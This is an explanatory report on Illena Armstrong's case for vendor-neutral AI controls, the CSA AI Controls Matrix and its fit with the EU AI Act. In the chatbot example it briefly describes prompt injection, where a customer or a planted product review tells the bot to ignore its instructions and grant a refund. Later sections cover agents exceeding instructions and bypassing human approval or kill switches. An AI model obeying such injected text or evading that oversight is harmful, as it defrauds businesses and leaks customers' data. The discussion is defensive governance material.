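# Illena Armstrong on AI security controls, governance frameworks and the CSA AI Controls Matrix

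## Armstrong's case for vendor-neutral AI controls

Illena Armstrong is president of the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a nonprofit that publishes guidance on securing cloud computing and artificial intelligence. She finished a master's degree in literature and education at Northeastern University in 1998, then went to work as a reporter and wrote about cybersecurity for more than 20 years, according to the university's profile of her, *From Ernest Hemingway to cybersecurity*. Her official CSA biography, *Illena Armstrong*, lists her previous job as vice president of editorial at SC Media, a trade publication for the information security industry. She joined CSA as president in 2021.

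Jim Reavis, CSA's chief executive, founded the organisation in 2009, when many companies doubted that they should rent computing power over the internet. CSA now has about 250,000 individual and 500 corporate members. In *Celebrating 15 Years of Leadership in Cloud Security*, an episode of the podcast On Location With Sean Martin and Marco Ciappelli from shortly before a CSA summit on 6 May 2024, Reavis said that CSA had planned from the start to do research, set up chapters around the world, teach, and certify people and organisations. Its work on AI follows the same plan and has produced a catalogue of safeguards called the AI Controls Matrix (AICM), a training certificate, and an AI extension of STAR, its public registry of security assessments.

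Armstrong argues that organisations need a shared set of AI safeguards, independent of any one supplier, to make their systems secure and trustworthy. She offers the AICM as an example.

### Controls and frameworks

A control is a safeguard an organisation uses to reduce a risk, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login or having a manager check every three months who has access to a database. A control objective specifies what the safeguard must achieve, but not how. A control framework is an organised catalogue of these objectives. Companies can use it to find gaps in their own defences, customers to question suppliers, and auditors to decide what to inspect.

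The AICM is a framework for AI systems that run in the cloud. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) reports that version 1.1 has 247 control objectives in 18 subject areas. The first objective, in Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, requires an organisation to write, approve, apply and maintain policies for audit and assurance. This requirement applies regardless of whose software the organisation has bought, which is what CSA means by "vendor-neutral", or "vendor-agnostic", the term in Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025). The alternative is guidance from a supplier, such as a cloud company's manual on which of its own settings to switch on. Such a manual may be more precise than anything in the AICM, but a buyer cannot use it to compare two suppliers.

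### What Armstrong has said

Armstrong's public statements on the subject are few and mostly general. The earliest relevant one is from May 2021, soon after she joined the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), when it was starting a programme for senior executives. She said in a CSA press release that the organisation had interviewed many security chiefs about their difficulties, and that common themes included cloud compliance and third-party risk, which is the risk a company takes on through its suppliers.

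Armstrong returned to both themes in the 2024 podcast, this time in relation to AI. She recalled that security chiefs had once worried about putting their most valuable data in the cloud, and that the pandemic had pushed the remaining sceptics into it. Cloud services then sped up the adoption of generative AI. She listed regulation and compliance among the topics that occupied CSA's members, and said that a company has to maintain the controls it runs itself and also confirm that its cloud providers are meeting their obligations.

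She also spoke about shared responsibility, the division of security duties between a cloud provider and its customer. Typically the provider protects the data centres and underlying software, while the customer protects its own accounts, data and settings. Armstrong had just taken part in Cyber Storm, an exercise run by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which that year simulated cloud threats with cascading effects. Some participants realised that they needed to revisit their incident response plans and better understand which duties were theirs. Her remedy was to bring security chiefs from large customers together with the major cloud providers in one room. She also said that AI acts faster than people can think, so people must supply the creativity, critical thinking and emotional intelligence while AI takes on routine work and large data sets.

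Armstrong's remarks fit together as an argument, though she has not presented them as one. Companies depend on AI and cloud services that they do not run, and they cannot see how well the supplier protects them. If every customer writes its own questions, suppliers answer hundreds of different questionnaires and nobody can compare the answers. Reavis touched on this in the same conversation when he described European banks that wanted to pool their assessments of suppliers instead of each repeating them. A common catalogue gives customers and suppliers one set of questions, but only if it suits every supplier's products.

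Her fullest statement is *Safe AI needs all voices* (SecurityBrief US, 2026), an article published on 5 March for International Women's Day. She treats bias in AI systems as a security risk and points to the AICM's guidance on bias monitoring, fairness checks and data lineage (a record of where data came from and what happened to it). She asks organisations to audit the make-up of their AI development teams, sponsor women into security roles, and make equity review part of AI governance. She also warns that AI agents, which act on their own within a business process, make companies more productive but bring unprecedented levels of risk, though she does not describe a particular failure. Later that month, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced a separate nonprofit, the CSAI Foundation, to continue its AI work, focusing on how agents identify themselves, what they are allowed to do, and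 how people can trust their behaviour.

None of Armstrong's known statements addresses the EU AI Act or STAR for AI. Her comments on regulation are no more detailed than those she made in the 2024 podcast. CSA's detailed claims on both subjects come from her colleagues, chiefly Reavis, chief technology officer Daniele Catteddu and researcher Marina Bregkou, and are not evidence of her views.

### Bias without an attacker

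The most contestable claim in the 2026 article is that biased behaviour in AI models is a form of "meaningful system vulnerabilities". Armstrong starts from the observation, which few would dispute, that models can absorb inequities from their training data. She mentions hiring algorithms that penalise résumé wording associated with women, and generative models that fall back on gender stereotypes when they describe leaders. She counts such failures as vulnerabilities because the system behaves in ways its designers presumably did not intend and its users cannot trust.

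Security specialists generally use "vulnerability" more narrowly. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) define AI security as resilience against intentional attacks. Their account has three elements: an asset of value, an adversary who wants to harm or misuse it, and a vulnerability, which is a weakness the adversary can exploit. A fault that involves no adversary belongs to what they call AI safety, the avoidance of unintended harm. They include inherent bias in this category, and one of their examples is a medical system that is secure against data breaches but unsafe because of its built-in biases.

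They explain why the distinction matters with a comparison from computer networks, where the right protection for a message depends on whether the corruption is accidental or deliberate. Noise on a line can garble a message, so the sender can attach a checksum, a short value that the recipient recomputes to see whether the message has changed. A checksum does not protect against a person who alters the message deliberately, because that person can compute a new checksum to match. The sender then needs a code that depends on a secret key.

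To find bias in hiring software, someone has to compare the software's results for men and women with similar qualifications. A team hired to attack the system could probe it for weeks without noticing the bias, and stricter access rules would not reduce it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also separates security from bias. Its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a section of the AI Risk Management Framework that is now under revision, lists "secure and resilient" and "fair with harmful bias managed" as two characteristics of trustworthy AI. Ken Huang, a CSA volunteer who co-chairs two of its AI working groups, makes the same distinction in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2024), a CSA blog post with the same main title as the paper by Lin and colleagues. He ties security to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and discusses biased recruitment, the example Armstrong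 uses, under safety. He does acknowledge one way a security problem can cause biased outputs, which is when an attacker corrupts or poisons the training data.

Armstrong's claim is too broad by the usual definition, but it has some merit because people can exploit a bias that nobody planted. Lin and colleagues note that adversaries might use a model's predictable biases for targeted disinformation. In the résumé case, applicants might learn which phrases the software rewards and fill weak applications with them. The flaw that had been hurting honest candidates would then also let applicants manipulate the system, and the employer would have a security problem in the strict sense.

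Armstrong's article also covers more than security. She asks for AI that is secure, safe, trustworthy and reliable, and a biased system falls short of that whether or not anyone attacks it. NIST's framework supports this wider view, since it counts both fairness and security as parts of trustworthiness that developers must balance. Catteddu (2025), also at CSA, takes a similar view in *Strategic Implementation of the CSA AI Controls Matrix*, naming algorithmic bias alongside data poisoning and model manipulation as risks for which traditional cybersecurity frameworks are insufficient. Cloud Security Alliance's *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* is more careful, listing resistance to attack among the technical attributes of a trustworthy service and putting fairness in another group with accountability, privacy and legal compliance.

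Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*, a third-party listing of an earlier release, places Bias and Fairness Assessment among the governance controls, between AI Impact Assessment and Ethics Committee. It lists Data Poisoning Prevention & Detection with the data controls. Armstrong's description of the bias controls as "technical AI security controls" therefore does not quite fit the matrix. Her practical point still holds, because a company that works through the AICM will have to consider bias however the control is classified.

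Calling fairness part of security still has consequences. A buyer may take a good security assessment as evidence that a product treats people fairly, and a manager may hand fairness problems to security staff who have never compared outcomes between groups. The two aims can also conflict. Lin and colleagues point out that training a model aggressively to withstand attacks may make it less fair on ordinary inputs. A company that treats fairness as part of security could easily miss this trade-off.

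Armstrong's argument for diverse teams is closer to ordinary security practice. Before testing a system, security staff write a threat model, which describes who might attack it and how. She argues that people with similar backgrounds make similar assumptions and so test against similar threats. This is plausible, and it applies to deliberate attacks as much as to bias. She also says that diverse teams are demonstrably better at finding unusual cases and unintended consequences, but she names no study. A varied team may think of more things to check, but somebody still has to measure the results. Her call for equity review therefore probably matters more than her call for diverse hiring if the aim is to catch a biased product before release.

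### Who writes the controls

Armstrong defends vendor neutrality in the Northeastern profile. The profile is undated, but it describes a set of nearly 250 security benchmarks, which fits the AICM, so it probably dates from after the matrix's release in July 2025. Armstrong says the set is unusual in covering risks from supply chains to transparency and accountability while staying vendor-neutral. She says many of CSA's experts come from major AI and cloud providers and see value in improving the systems they develop or deploy "without being tied to a specific product or service". Northeastern has an interest in the matter, since Cloud Security Alliance (2025) announced the university as its partner in a training programme on AI safety, which became the Trusted AI Safety Expert certificate.

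Her answer addresses one worry about neutrality, that the framework might steer buyers towards a particular vendor's product. The membership of CSA's AI bodies gives some reason to believe her. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Safety Initiative* lists an executive leadership council with people from Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with CISA and the nonprofit Center for Internet Security. Armstrong sits with the council as an observer. The companies compete, so if one proposed a control that only its own service could satisfy, the others would have good reason to object.

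Rivalry among the providers does not address the other worry, that the framework might be too easy on all of them. Competing providers share an interest in controls they already meet and in wording that leaves the expensive duties with the customer. This would show in how the framework handles shared responsibility, the subject Armstrong raised in 2024. When a customer's AI service leaks data, much depends on whether the framework made the provider or the customer responsible for the safeguard that failed, and Google and Microsoft both benefit if it was the customer. Armstrong's remark that the providers' experts want product-neutral guidance is probably true, but product-neutral guidance could still favor providers over customers.

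There are still good reasons to involve the providers. They know how their systems fail, and controls written without that knowledge might be impossible to carry out or might miss the real weaknesses. Large customers are also represented at CSA, where the council's other observers include executives listed under the lender Sallie Mae and the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. The membership lists show that providers had the opportunity and motive to soften controls in the AICM, but not that they did so.

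Money is the other source of doubt. CSA says that a council open to all its corporate members oversees its AI activities and helps shape strategy. Precize announced in *Cloud Security Alliance's brand-new AI Controls Matrix (AICM v1.0)* that CSA had named it a contributor to the matrix. Google Cloud sponsored CSA's *State of AI and Security Survey* (Baron, 2024), whose front pages describe Google Cloud's products. The security companies Rubrik, Qualys and Zscaler are members of the CSAI Foundation, which in August 2026 launched a centre on protecting and recovering data in the age of AI agents. The centre's lead benefactor is Rubrik, which sells data protection and recovery. Even if the centre's guidance were neutral between products, Rubrik would still gain from it, because a sponsor can influence which problems get attention. CSA also benefits from wider use of the matrix, which increases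 demand for its training and its assurance programme.

CSA does offer safeguards. Armstrong points to its open working groups, to which practitioners at any stage of their careers can contribute, and a separate council of nonprofit organisations oversees the AI work from outside the industry. But a cloud provider can pay its staff to attend meetings for months, which a small customer or a civil society group seldom can, and a CSA working-group page lists a sales address for companies that want a seat "at the forefront" of the work. Publishing the AICM is a better protection than the working groups or the council, because it does not depend on who took part. Anyone can read the matrix's control objectives, see which duties fall on the provider and which on the customer, and look for requirements in laws or rival standards that it omits.

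## How the AI Controls Matrix works

The first version of the AICM, from July 2025, had 243 control objectives, and version 1.1, which CSA released in June 2026, has 247. Both versions have the same 18 subject areas, which CSA calls domains. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes the AICM as a superset of version 4.1 of the Cloud Controls Matrix (CCM), CSA's older catalogue of cloud security controls. A company that already follows the CCM can keep that work and add the AI controls.

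### What comes from the cloud and what is new

Seventeen of the 18 domains come from the CCM, one of them under a slightly different name. Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix*, a practitioner's guide to the first version, lists them all, including encryption, data centre security, human resources, logging and supply chain management. Some of the controls are not specific to AI. One in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) requires a policy against leaving confidential data visible at unattended workspaces. Such controls still matter because an AI service depends on ordinary servers and staff. Someone who steals an administrator's password may be able to copy a model without knowing anything about machine learning.

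The eighteenth domain, Model Security, is the main addition. It has been in the matrix since the first version, although Virtualization Review lists it among the changes in version 1.1. Its 13 controls, numbered MDS-01 to MDS-13, follow a model from training to daily use:

- MDS-01 covers the security of the training pipeline, the systems that turn data into a model.
- MDS-02 requires scans of model files for hidden attacks.
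- MDS-03 to MDS-05 deal with the model's documentation: who approves it, what it must contain, and whether it still matches the current model.
- MDS-06 and MDS-07 require an organisation to assess how attackers might fool the model and then to harden it against them.
- MDS-08 and MDS-09 use cryptographic fingerprints and signatures to reveal whether anyone has altered or replaced the model.
- MDS-10 and MDS-11 cover monitoring for sudden changes in performance and plans for when the model fails.
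- MDS-12 requires a risk assessment of open models, which anyone can download.
- MDS-13 concerns safe file formats.

CSA also put AI controls in the older domains. Application and Interface Security includes the control against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. Two logging controls require a record of all of a model's inputs and outputs. A reader who looked only at Model Security would miss these controls and the bias control.

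### How CSA classifies each control

The matrix is a spreadsheet whose columns classify every control in five ways. The Cloud Security Alliance set out these classifications when it launched the first version.

| Classification | Values |
|---|---|
| Type | AI-specific; AI and cloud-related; cloud-specific |
| Ownership | The role or roles responsible for the control |
| Layer of the technology stack | Physical, network, compute, storage, application, data |
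| Lifecycle stage | Preparation, development, evaluation and validation, deployment, delivery, retirement |
| Threat category | Model manipulation; model theft; data poisoning; leaks of sensitive data; denial of service; other service failures; insecure apps or plugins; insecure supply chains; loss of governance or compliance |

Most of the nine threats are familiar from cloud security or are versions of familiar threats that target a model. Data poisoning, for instance, means planting harmful examples in a model's training data. None of the nine specifically covers bias in a system that nobody has attacked, or an AI agent that exceeds its instructions. Both could fall under loss of governance or compliance, but that category could cover almost anything.

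Ownership matters most to a buyer because it shows which company has to act. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) distinguishes five roles. Virtualization Review reports that a model provider develops, trains and distributes the model, while a cloud service provider supplies the infrastructure it runs on. CSA's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) describes an orchestrated service provider as offering a platform that connects models to a business's systems and governs their use. An application provider builds the product that people use. The AI customer uses these services, and CSA makes it responsible for controls against AI risks within its own organisation.

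### A chatbot on a rented model

Suppose a software company (the application provider) builds a customer-service chatbot and sells it to a retailer (the AI customer). The software company sends each question to the servers of an AI lab (the model provider) and pays for each answer, so it never holds the model's files. A third company's platform connects the chatbot to the retailer's order records, and a cloud company hosts the whole service. If the retailer built the chatbot itself, it would have the duties of both an application provider and a customer.

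CSA recommends four steps, which Bregkou lists as scope, select, implement and assess. To scope the work, the software company identifies what it needs to protect, which would include the standing instructions it gives the model, the documents the chatbot uses, the conversation logs and the connection to the order records.

The software company then selects the controls that apply to its role. The Cloud Security Alliance guidelines for application providers mark two of the 13 Model Security controls as not applicable, those on the training pipeline and on hardening the model. Hardening requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and application providers often lack that access. Several controls that the guidelines do assign to them also require it. For example, a company that rents a model cannot scan its files or compute their fingerprints. The guidelines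 give application providers the same duties whether they download a model or rent it, so the software company has to work out which ones it can carry out.

For the third step, implementation, CSA publishes separate guidelines for each role. The table shows how application providers and model providers divide the work for three controls, based on the application provider guidelines and Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026).

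| Control | AI lab (model provider) | Software company (application provider) | Retailer (AI customer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIS-15: keep instructions separate from data | Put markers and standard templates into the model's input pipeline | Label the user's text in the interface and pass it on in a standard template | Outside the shared duties unless CSA specifies otherwise |
| MDS-13: use safe model file formats | Save models in a secure format such as SafeTensor | Verify the format and rule out malicious code before loading a model | Outside the shared duties |
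| GRC-11: assess bias and fairness | Evaluate regularly for unequal effects on demographic groups | Do the same, and check that the interface adds no bias | Evaluate regularly for unequal effects on demographic groups |

AIS-15 requires mechanisms that let the model distinguish between the company's instructions, the customer's message and any documents it retrieves. The model receives all of these as one run of text, so a customer can tell the chatbot to ignore its instructions and promise a refund, or someone can hide the same request in a product review that the chatbot later processes. A company can, for example, use strings of characters to mark where the user's words begin and end. The guidelines also call for tests with hostile inputs and for logs of misread instructions.

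Markers work only if the model follows them, which depends largely on how the lab trained it. The software company could label every message correctly and still have a chatbot that follows an attacker's instructions. The control also doesn't specify how often the defence must succeed, so two suppliers could both truthfully claim to have such a mechanism even if attacks succeed far more often against one's chatbot than the other's.

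The shared guidelines give this duty to all four kinds of provider and not to the customer, so in this case large providers did not use the framework to push work onto customers, despite the suspicion that they might. But because four companies share the duty, the retailer could not tell from the matrix whether the lab or the software company had failed if an injected instruction made the chatbot reveal another shopper's address. It would need a contract that assigned responsibility.

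MDS-13, which concerns the format of model files, is more clear-cut. Engineers save a trained model as a file, a process called serialization, and some file formats can contain code that runs when a computer opens the file. A tampered model could take over the machine that loads it. Formats such as SafeTensor avoid this by storing the model's numbers without executable code. In the chatbot example, the lab loads the file on its own servers, so the software company can only ask which format the lab uses. If the company switched to an open model and ran it itself, it would have to check the file. MDS-12 would then apply too, and its guidelines include checking where the model came from and observing its behaviour in an isolated environment.

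GRC-11 is the control closest to Armstrong's concern about bias, and its shared guidelines apply to every role. They call for measuring unequal effects on demographic groups, with documented thresholds and repeatable methods. The software company might send the chatbot the same complaint in several dialects and compare the replies. It should also study how different groups perceive the chatbot's answers and let people appeal biased decisions. The documentation controls also require the lab to record potential biases in its training data and the model's outputs.

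CSA does not specify how large a difference between groups is acceptable, so a company can choose a lenient threshold. A single figure would be hard to justify for systems as different as a shopping assistant and a medical tool. The requirement to document the threshold is still useful, because the retailer can ask to see it and object before signing.

In the last step, the software company assesses its work with the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), which pairs the text of the controls with 320 questions on whether the organisation complies. The software company can answer the questions for the chatbot and put them to the lab, and the retailer can compare the software company's answers with a rival supplier's. The answers are self-reported, and CSA publishes separate auditing guidelines for checking them.

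### Agents and the most severe risks

If the retailer lets the chatbot issue refunds without asking anyone, the chatbot becomes an agent, the kind of system whose risks Armstrong called unprecedented. Cloud security controls deal mainly with who can enter a system and what they can reach inside it. The agent is already inside and has permission to move money, so the retailer's main concern is whether it will use that permission as intended.

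Version 1.1 contains controls for this situation. The full text of AIS-11 is "Establish security boundaries for agents", and the Cloud Security Alliance guidelines expand on it with limits on each agent's access, penetration tests and decoy assets that reveal when something has crossed a boundary. AIS-13 requires companies to run an agent's tools in isolated environments, so that a fault in one does not spread. Under GRC-15, on human supervision, people must approve high-impact decisions, and reviewers must be able to halt the system. The retailer could use these controls to prevent many expensive mistakes by restricting the agent to the refund tool and requiring a member of staff to approve any refund above £100.

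CSA itself considers controls of this kind insufficient for the worst cases. Its *Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026) argues that traditional risk frameworks do not consider systems that act autonomously and use tools at scale. It also argues that many existing controls are too abstract to validate, too static to capture what a system does while it runs, and too narrow for failures that spread across many systems. Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) says the AICM itself does not yet fully address autonomous behaviour, uncontrolled escalation or loss of human oversight.

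The text of version 1.1 supports the complaint about abstraction. The guidelines for isolating tools, protecting stored data and separating instructions from data all follow the same six steps. Five cover policy scope, staff roles, documentation, periodic review and training, and only the sixth calls for technical tests. A company could therefore produce most of the expected evidence without anyone attacking the system. The application provider guidelines for GRC-15 give reviewers the means to halt an AI process, but do not prescribe a test of whether the halt works when an agent is halfway through a series of payments.

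The CSAI Foundation announced the Catastrophic Risk Annex on 29 April 2026 as an extension of the AICM for failures with large-scale, irreversible consequences. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that backs work on AI safety, supports the project. The foundation plans to identify existing controls relevant to catastrophic risk, write new ones to fill gaps, and define the evidence an independent assessor would need. An assessor might test whether an agent can bypass human approval, or whether a kill switch works under pressure.

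The April plan had four phases:

- From June to September 2026, the project would write controls on autonomy, tool use and containment, along with a catalogue of high-risk scenarios.
- From October to December 2026, it would develop tests, including tests of whether a system resists attempts to talk it out of its restrictions.
- From January to June 2027, it would train assessors and run pilot assessments with AI labs, cloud providers and other companies.
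- From July to December 2027, it would publish entries in CSA's public registry, comparisons between organisations and a report on the state of catastrophic risk controls.

On 5 August 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced the launch of the project again, this time in three phases, and still described the controls as a future product, to be developed in the first phase. Virtualization Review's *CSAI Foundation Expands Agentic AI Security Push* had already noted that the April announcement included no specific control text. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's undated project page, *Catastrophic Risk Annex*, an expert group is writing and testing the controls. The page schedules drafting for 2026–2027, whereas the April plan allowed until September 2026, though the longer period may include revisions after the pilots. The target for completion is still December 2027.

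The foundation has also taken on Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM), a specification that deals more directly with what agents do while they run. Vanta, a corporate member of CSA, contributed it in April. According to Virtualization Review, a system that conforms to AARM intercepts an agent's action before it takes effect, checks it against policy and the context so far, and keeps a record that would reveal tampering. Such a system would check every payment the refund agent tries to make, whereas an audit might examine the agent's controls once a year. AARM is separate from the AICM, and a company can complete the matrix's questionnaire without adopting AARM.

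Even when finished, the Annex may address some severe risks better than others. Pilot audits of individual organisations can show whether a particular kill switch works, but they are less likely to reveal a fault that would affect hundreds of companies at once because they all rent the same model.

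## What the matrix does for compliance with the EU AI Act

The European Union published its AI Act in 2024, two months after Armstrong named regulation among the concerns of CSA's members. The Act bans a few uses of AI, requires openness about some others, and places the most duties on "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of regulated products (Annex I) and systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring and law enforcement (Annex III). A retailer's customer-service chatbot would probably not be high-risk, but a tool that ranks job applicants almost certainly would be, even if the same software company sold both.

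Because AI laws and standards overlap, CSA recommends that a company selling in several countries build one set of safeguards and check each new rule against it, rather than start a new project for each set of rules. When the matrix launched, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) said that implementing it prepares organisations for "the hundreds of international AI regulations and standards coming into effect", and it repeated the claim when the matrix won an industry award in 2026. Reavis made a more modest claim in the launch announcement, saying that the matrix connects ethical guidelines to practice and helps companies agree on their responsibilities. Catteddu made the strongest claim, writing that the mappings to the Act and three other documents "provide direct compliance pathways".

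A single set of controls saves work. For example, the matrix requires a record of a model's inputs and outputs, and the Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs. The company with the applicant-ranking tool could build one logging system and show its records to customers, auditors and regulators. The savings depend on how many requirements the matrix and the Act share.

### What the mapping counts

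CSA checked each of the matrix's 247 controls against the Act and recorded whether it found a full counterpart, a partial one or none. It did the same for four other documents. Bregkou gives the totals for version 1.1 and a star rating for each document.

| Document | Full counterpart | Partial counterpart | No counterpart | CSA's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4, a German catalogue of criteria for AI cloud services | 210 | 34 | 3 | 5 stars |
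| ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems | 145 | 97 | 5 | 4 stars |
| AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents | 70 | 73 | 104 | 4 stars |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 | 3 stars |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and AI 600-1, its companion on generative AI | 18 | 119 | 110 | 2 stars |

The Act has a full counterpart for 20% of the matrix's controls, compared with 59% for ISO/IEC 42001 and 7% for the NIST documents. Bregkou expected the Act and the NIST documents to match less closely because they deal with risk and regulation and leave out much of the practical detail in a catalogue of controls.

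The star ratings reflect judgment as well as these counts. AIUC-1 has no counterpart for 104 controls, compared with 85 for the Act, yet it receives the higher rating. Bregkou explains that AIUC-1 matches the AI-specific controls well, and that 97 of the 104 concern subjects such as physical security and staffing, which it deliberately leaves to other standards. But Bregkou also calls the gaps in the NIST documents deliberate, and those documents receive only two stars. The counts are therefore a better measure of how closely two documents match.

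### The direction of the comparison

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM to EU AI Act Mapping* (2025), a draft that CSA opened for public comment, checks whether the Act has text related to each control in the matrix. This shows how much of the matrix the Act covers. It does not measure how much of the Act the matrix satisfies, which a company trying to comply needs to know.

In CSA's mapping, 162 controls have at least a partial counterpart in the EU AI Act. That total doesn't show how much of the Act the controls cover, because they could relate to duties throughout the law or to only a few articles. For example, if 8 of a catalogue's 10 controls each match a different duty in a law with 40 duties, 80% of the controls have a match, but a company that carries out all 10 has done work related to only 20% of the duties.

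A control can have a full counterpart in the Act and still cover only part of a duty. For example, a control might require a company to log a model's outputs, while a law requires it to also log the name of the employee who checked them. The law covers everything in the control, so the mapping would show no gap, but a company that did only what the control requires would break the law. CSA also looked for counterparts in the Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but do not create duties, so a control that matches only a recital does not correspond to any duty.

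The 85 controls without a counterpart are safeguards that CSA recommends but could not find in the Act, so they do not count against the matrix.

The mapping is most useful to a company that already meets one of the other documents and wants to adopt the matrix. Bregkou says that organisations certified against BSI AIC4 would need few additional controls, and the counts support this, since 210 of the matrix's 247 controls have a full counterpart in AIC4. The counts do not justify Catteddu's proposal for dashboards that automatically translate progress on the controls into compliance with the Act, because such a dashboard could show every control as complete and omit a duty that has no matching control.

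When CSA launched the matrix in July 2025, Catteddu wrote in a CSA post that "reverse mappings", which would look for gaps in the matrix relative to another standard, would follow "in the near future". CSA does not appear to have published one for the Act. Its download page for the first version, updated in October 2025, lists a mapping to the Act but no reverse mapping, as does Bregkou's contents list for version 1.1. For now, a company has to go through the Act duty by duty and look for the relevant controls itself.

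### Cybersecurity under Article 15

Bregkou argues that the gaps between the matrix and the Act exist because the Act focuses on subjects such as transparency, risk assessment and human oversight, and "does not prescribe infrastructure security". On this view, the matrix covers what the Act leaves out, including data centre protection, encryption and security for staff devices.

Article 15 of the Act supports only part of this argument. Paragraph 1 (in Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*) requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Paragraph 5 (reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX) requires them to resist outsiders' attempts to exploit vulnerabilities to change how they work or what they produce. Where appropriate, a company must also protect against poisoned training data, tampering with pre-trained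 components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

The article requires a result that a company could hardly achieve without some measures such as disk encryption or locked server rooms, although Bregkou is right that the Act does not prescribe them. If an attacker broke in through an unpatched server and replaced the model that ranks job applicants, the system's outputs would change, as they would if the attacker had poisoned its training data, and the company could not excuse the failure on the grounds that the server was infrastructure.

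On this reading, the matrix is more useful for compliance than the mapping suggests, because an ordinary cloud control may help a company meet Article 15 even if CSA found no counterpart for it. The controls against data poisoning and model tampering are more directly relevant.

A company could still complete the matrix and fall short of Article 15. The law requires an "appropriate" level of security, but many of the matrix's controls don't specify one. Article 15 also covers accuracy, and a tool may rank applicants badly even if nobody can tamper with it.

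The matrix and the Act also divide responsibility differently. Under CSA's guidelines, application providers don't have to harden a model against attack. Under the Act, a company that sells an AI system under its own name is generally the provider of the whole system, even if it rents the model from an AI lab. The company with the applicant-ranking tool would therefore need either evidence from the lab that the model withstands attacks or its own defences around the model. It could use CSA's questionnaire to ask the lab for that evidence.

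### Duties that no security control discharges

Much of the Act concerns subjects other than security. The legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* lists the main duties of companies that provide high-risk systems. These companies must manage risks, control the quality of their data, write technical documentation, enable automatic logging, provide information to the organisations that use the system, and arrange human oversight. The matrix has controls on several of these subjects, and the records they produce could go into the technical documentation.

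The provider must also complete legal steps that are separate from safeguards. Before it puts a high-risk system on the market, it must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most Annex III uses, including hiring, the provider does this itself, but some biometric systems and many regulated products need an assessment by an outside body. The provider must then sign a declaration that the system conforms to the law and attach the CE mark. Most Annex III uses also require an entry in an EU database.

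A company could implement all 247 controls and still be unable to sell its applicant-ranking tool lawfully because it skipped the conformity assessment or registration. A listing in CSA's registry would not replace an entry in the EU's database.

The controls may still matter to a buyer. Casovan and Güçlütürk distinguish compliance, or meeting standards and regulations, from assurance, a broader evaluation meant to build confidence in a system's reliability and safety, in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. An employer choosing between two applicant-ranking tools might reasonably ask for both. The seller's answers to CSA's questionnaire could reveal weaknesses that a declaration of conformity would not.

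### Harmonised standards and the new deadlines

Under the Act, companies can follow a harmonised standard, which is easier than working out for themselves what a phrase like "appropriate level" requires. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a recognised European standards body writes at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews the finished standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, submits a reference to it for publication in the EU's Official Journal.

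Publishing the reference gives the standard its legal effect, a presumption of conformity. Article 40, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, presumes that a high-risk system which conforms to the standard also meets the Act's requirements, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". A company that uses another method can still comply, but it must itself show that the method meets the law.

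Neither the AICM nor ISO/IEC 42001 confers this presumption. The European Commission calls it "unique to harmonised standards". The European Ombudsman lists three recognised standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, and CSA is not one of them. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, and the European and international bodies have agreements, but it would still need a reference in the Official Journal under the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, counts only one harmonised standard with such a reference, which is neither the AICM nor ISO/IEC 42001.

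That standard is EN 18286 (prEN 18286 in draft). It covers quality management systems, the procedures a provider uses to control how it designs, documents and maintains its AI. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). They had published it by 30 July, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a clearer way to demonstrate conformity, especially with the Act's quality management requirements in Article 17. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's legal effect from 14 October, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal.

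EN 18286 also addresses cybersecurity, but as one of the subjects an organisation has to manage. A separate cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, was still a draft in July 2026, when a Slovenian edition appeared in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026). It is the standard that overlaps most with CSA's work, but companies cannot yet use it to obtain a presumption that their systems are secure. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models as of October 2026. The Commission refers AI labs to a voluntary code of practice, which does not confer a presumption.

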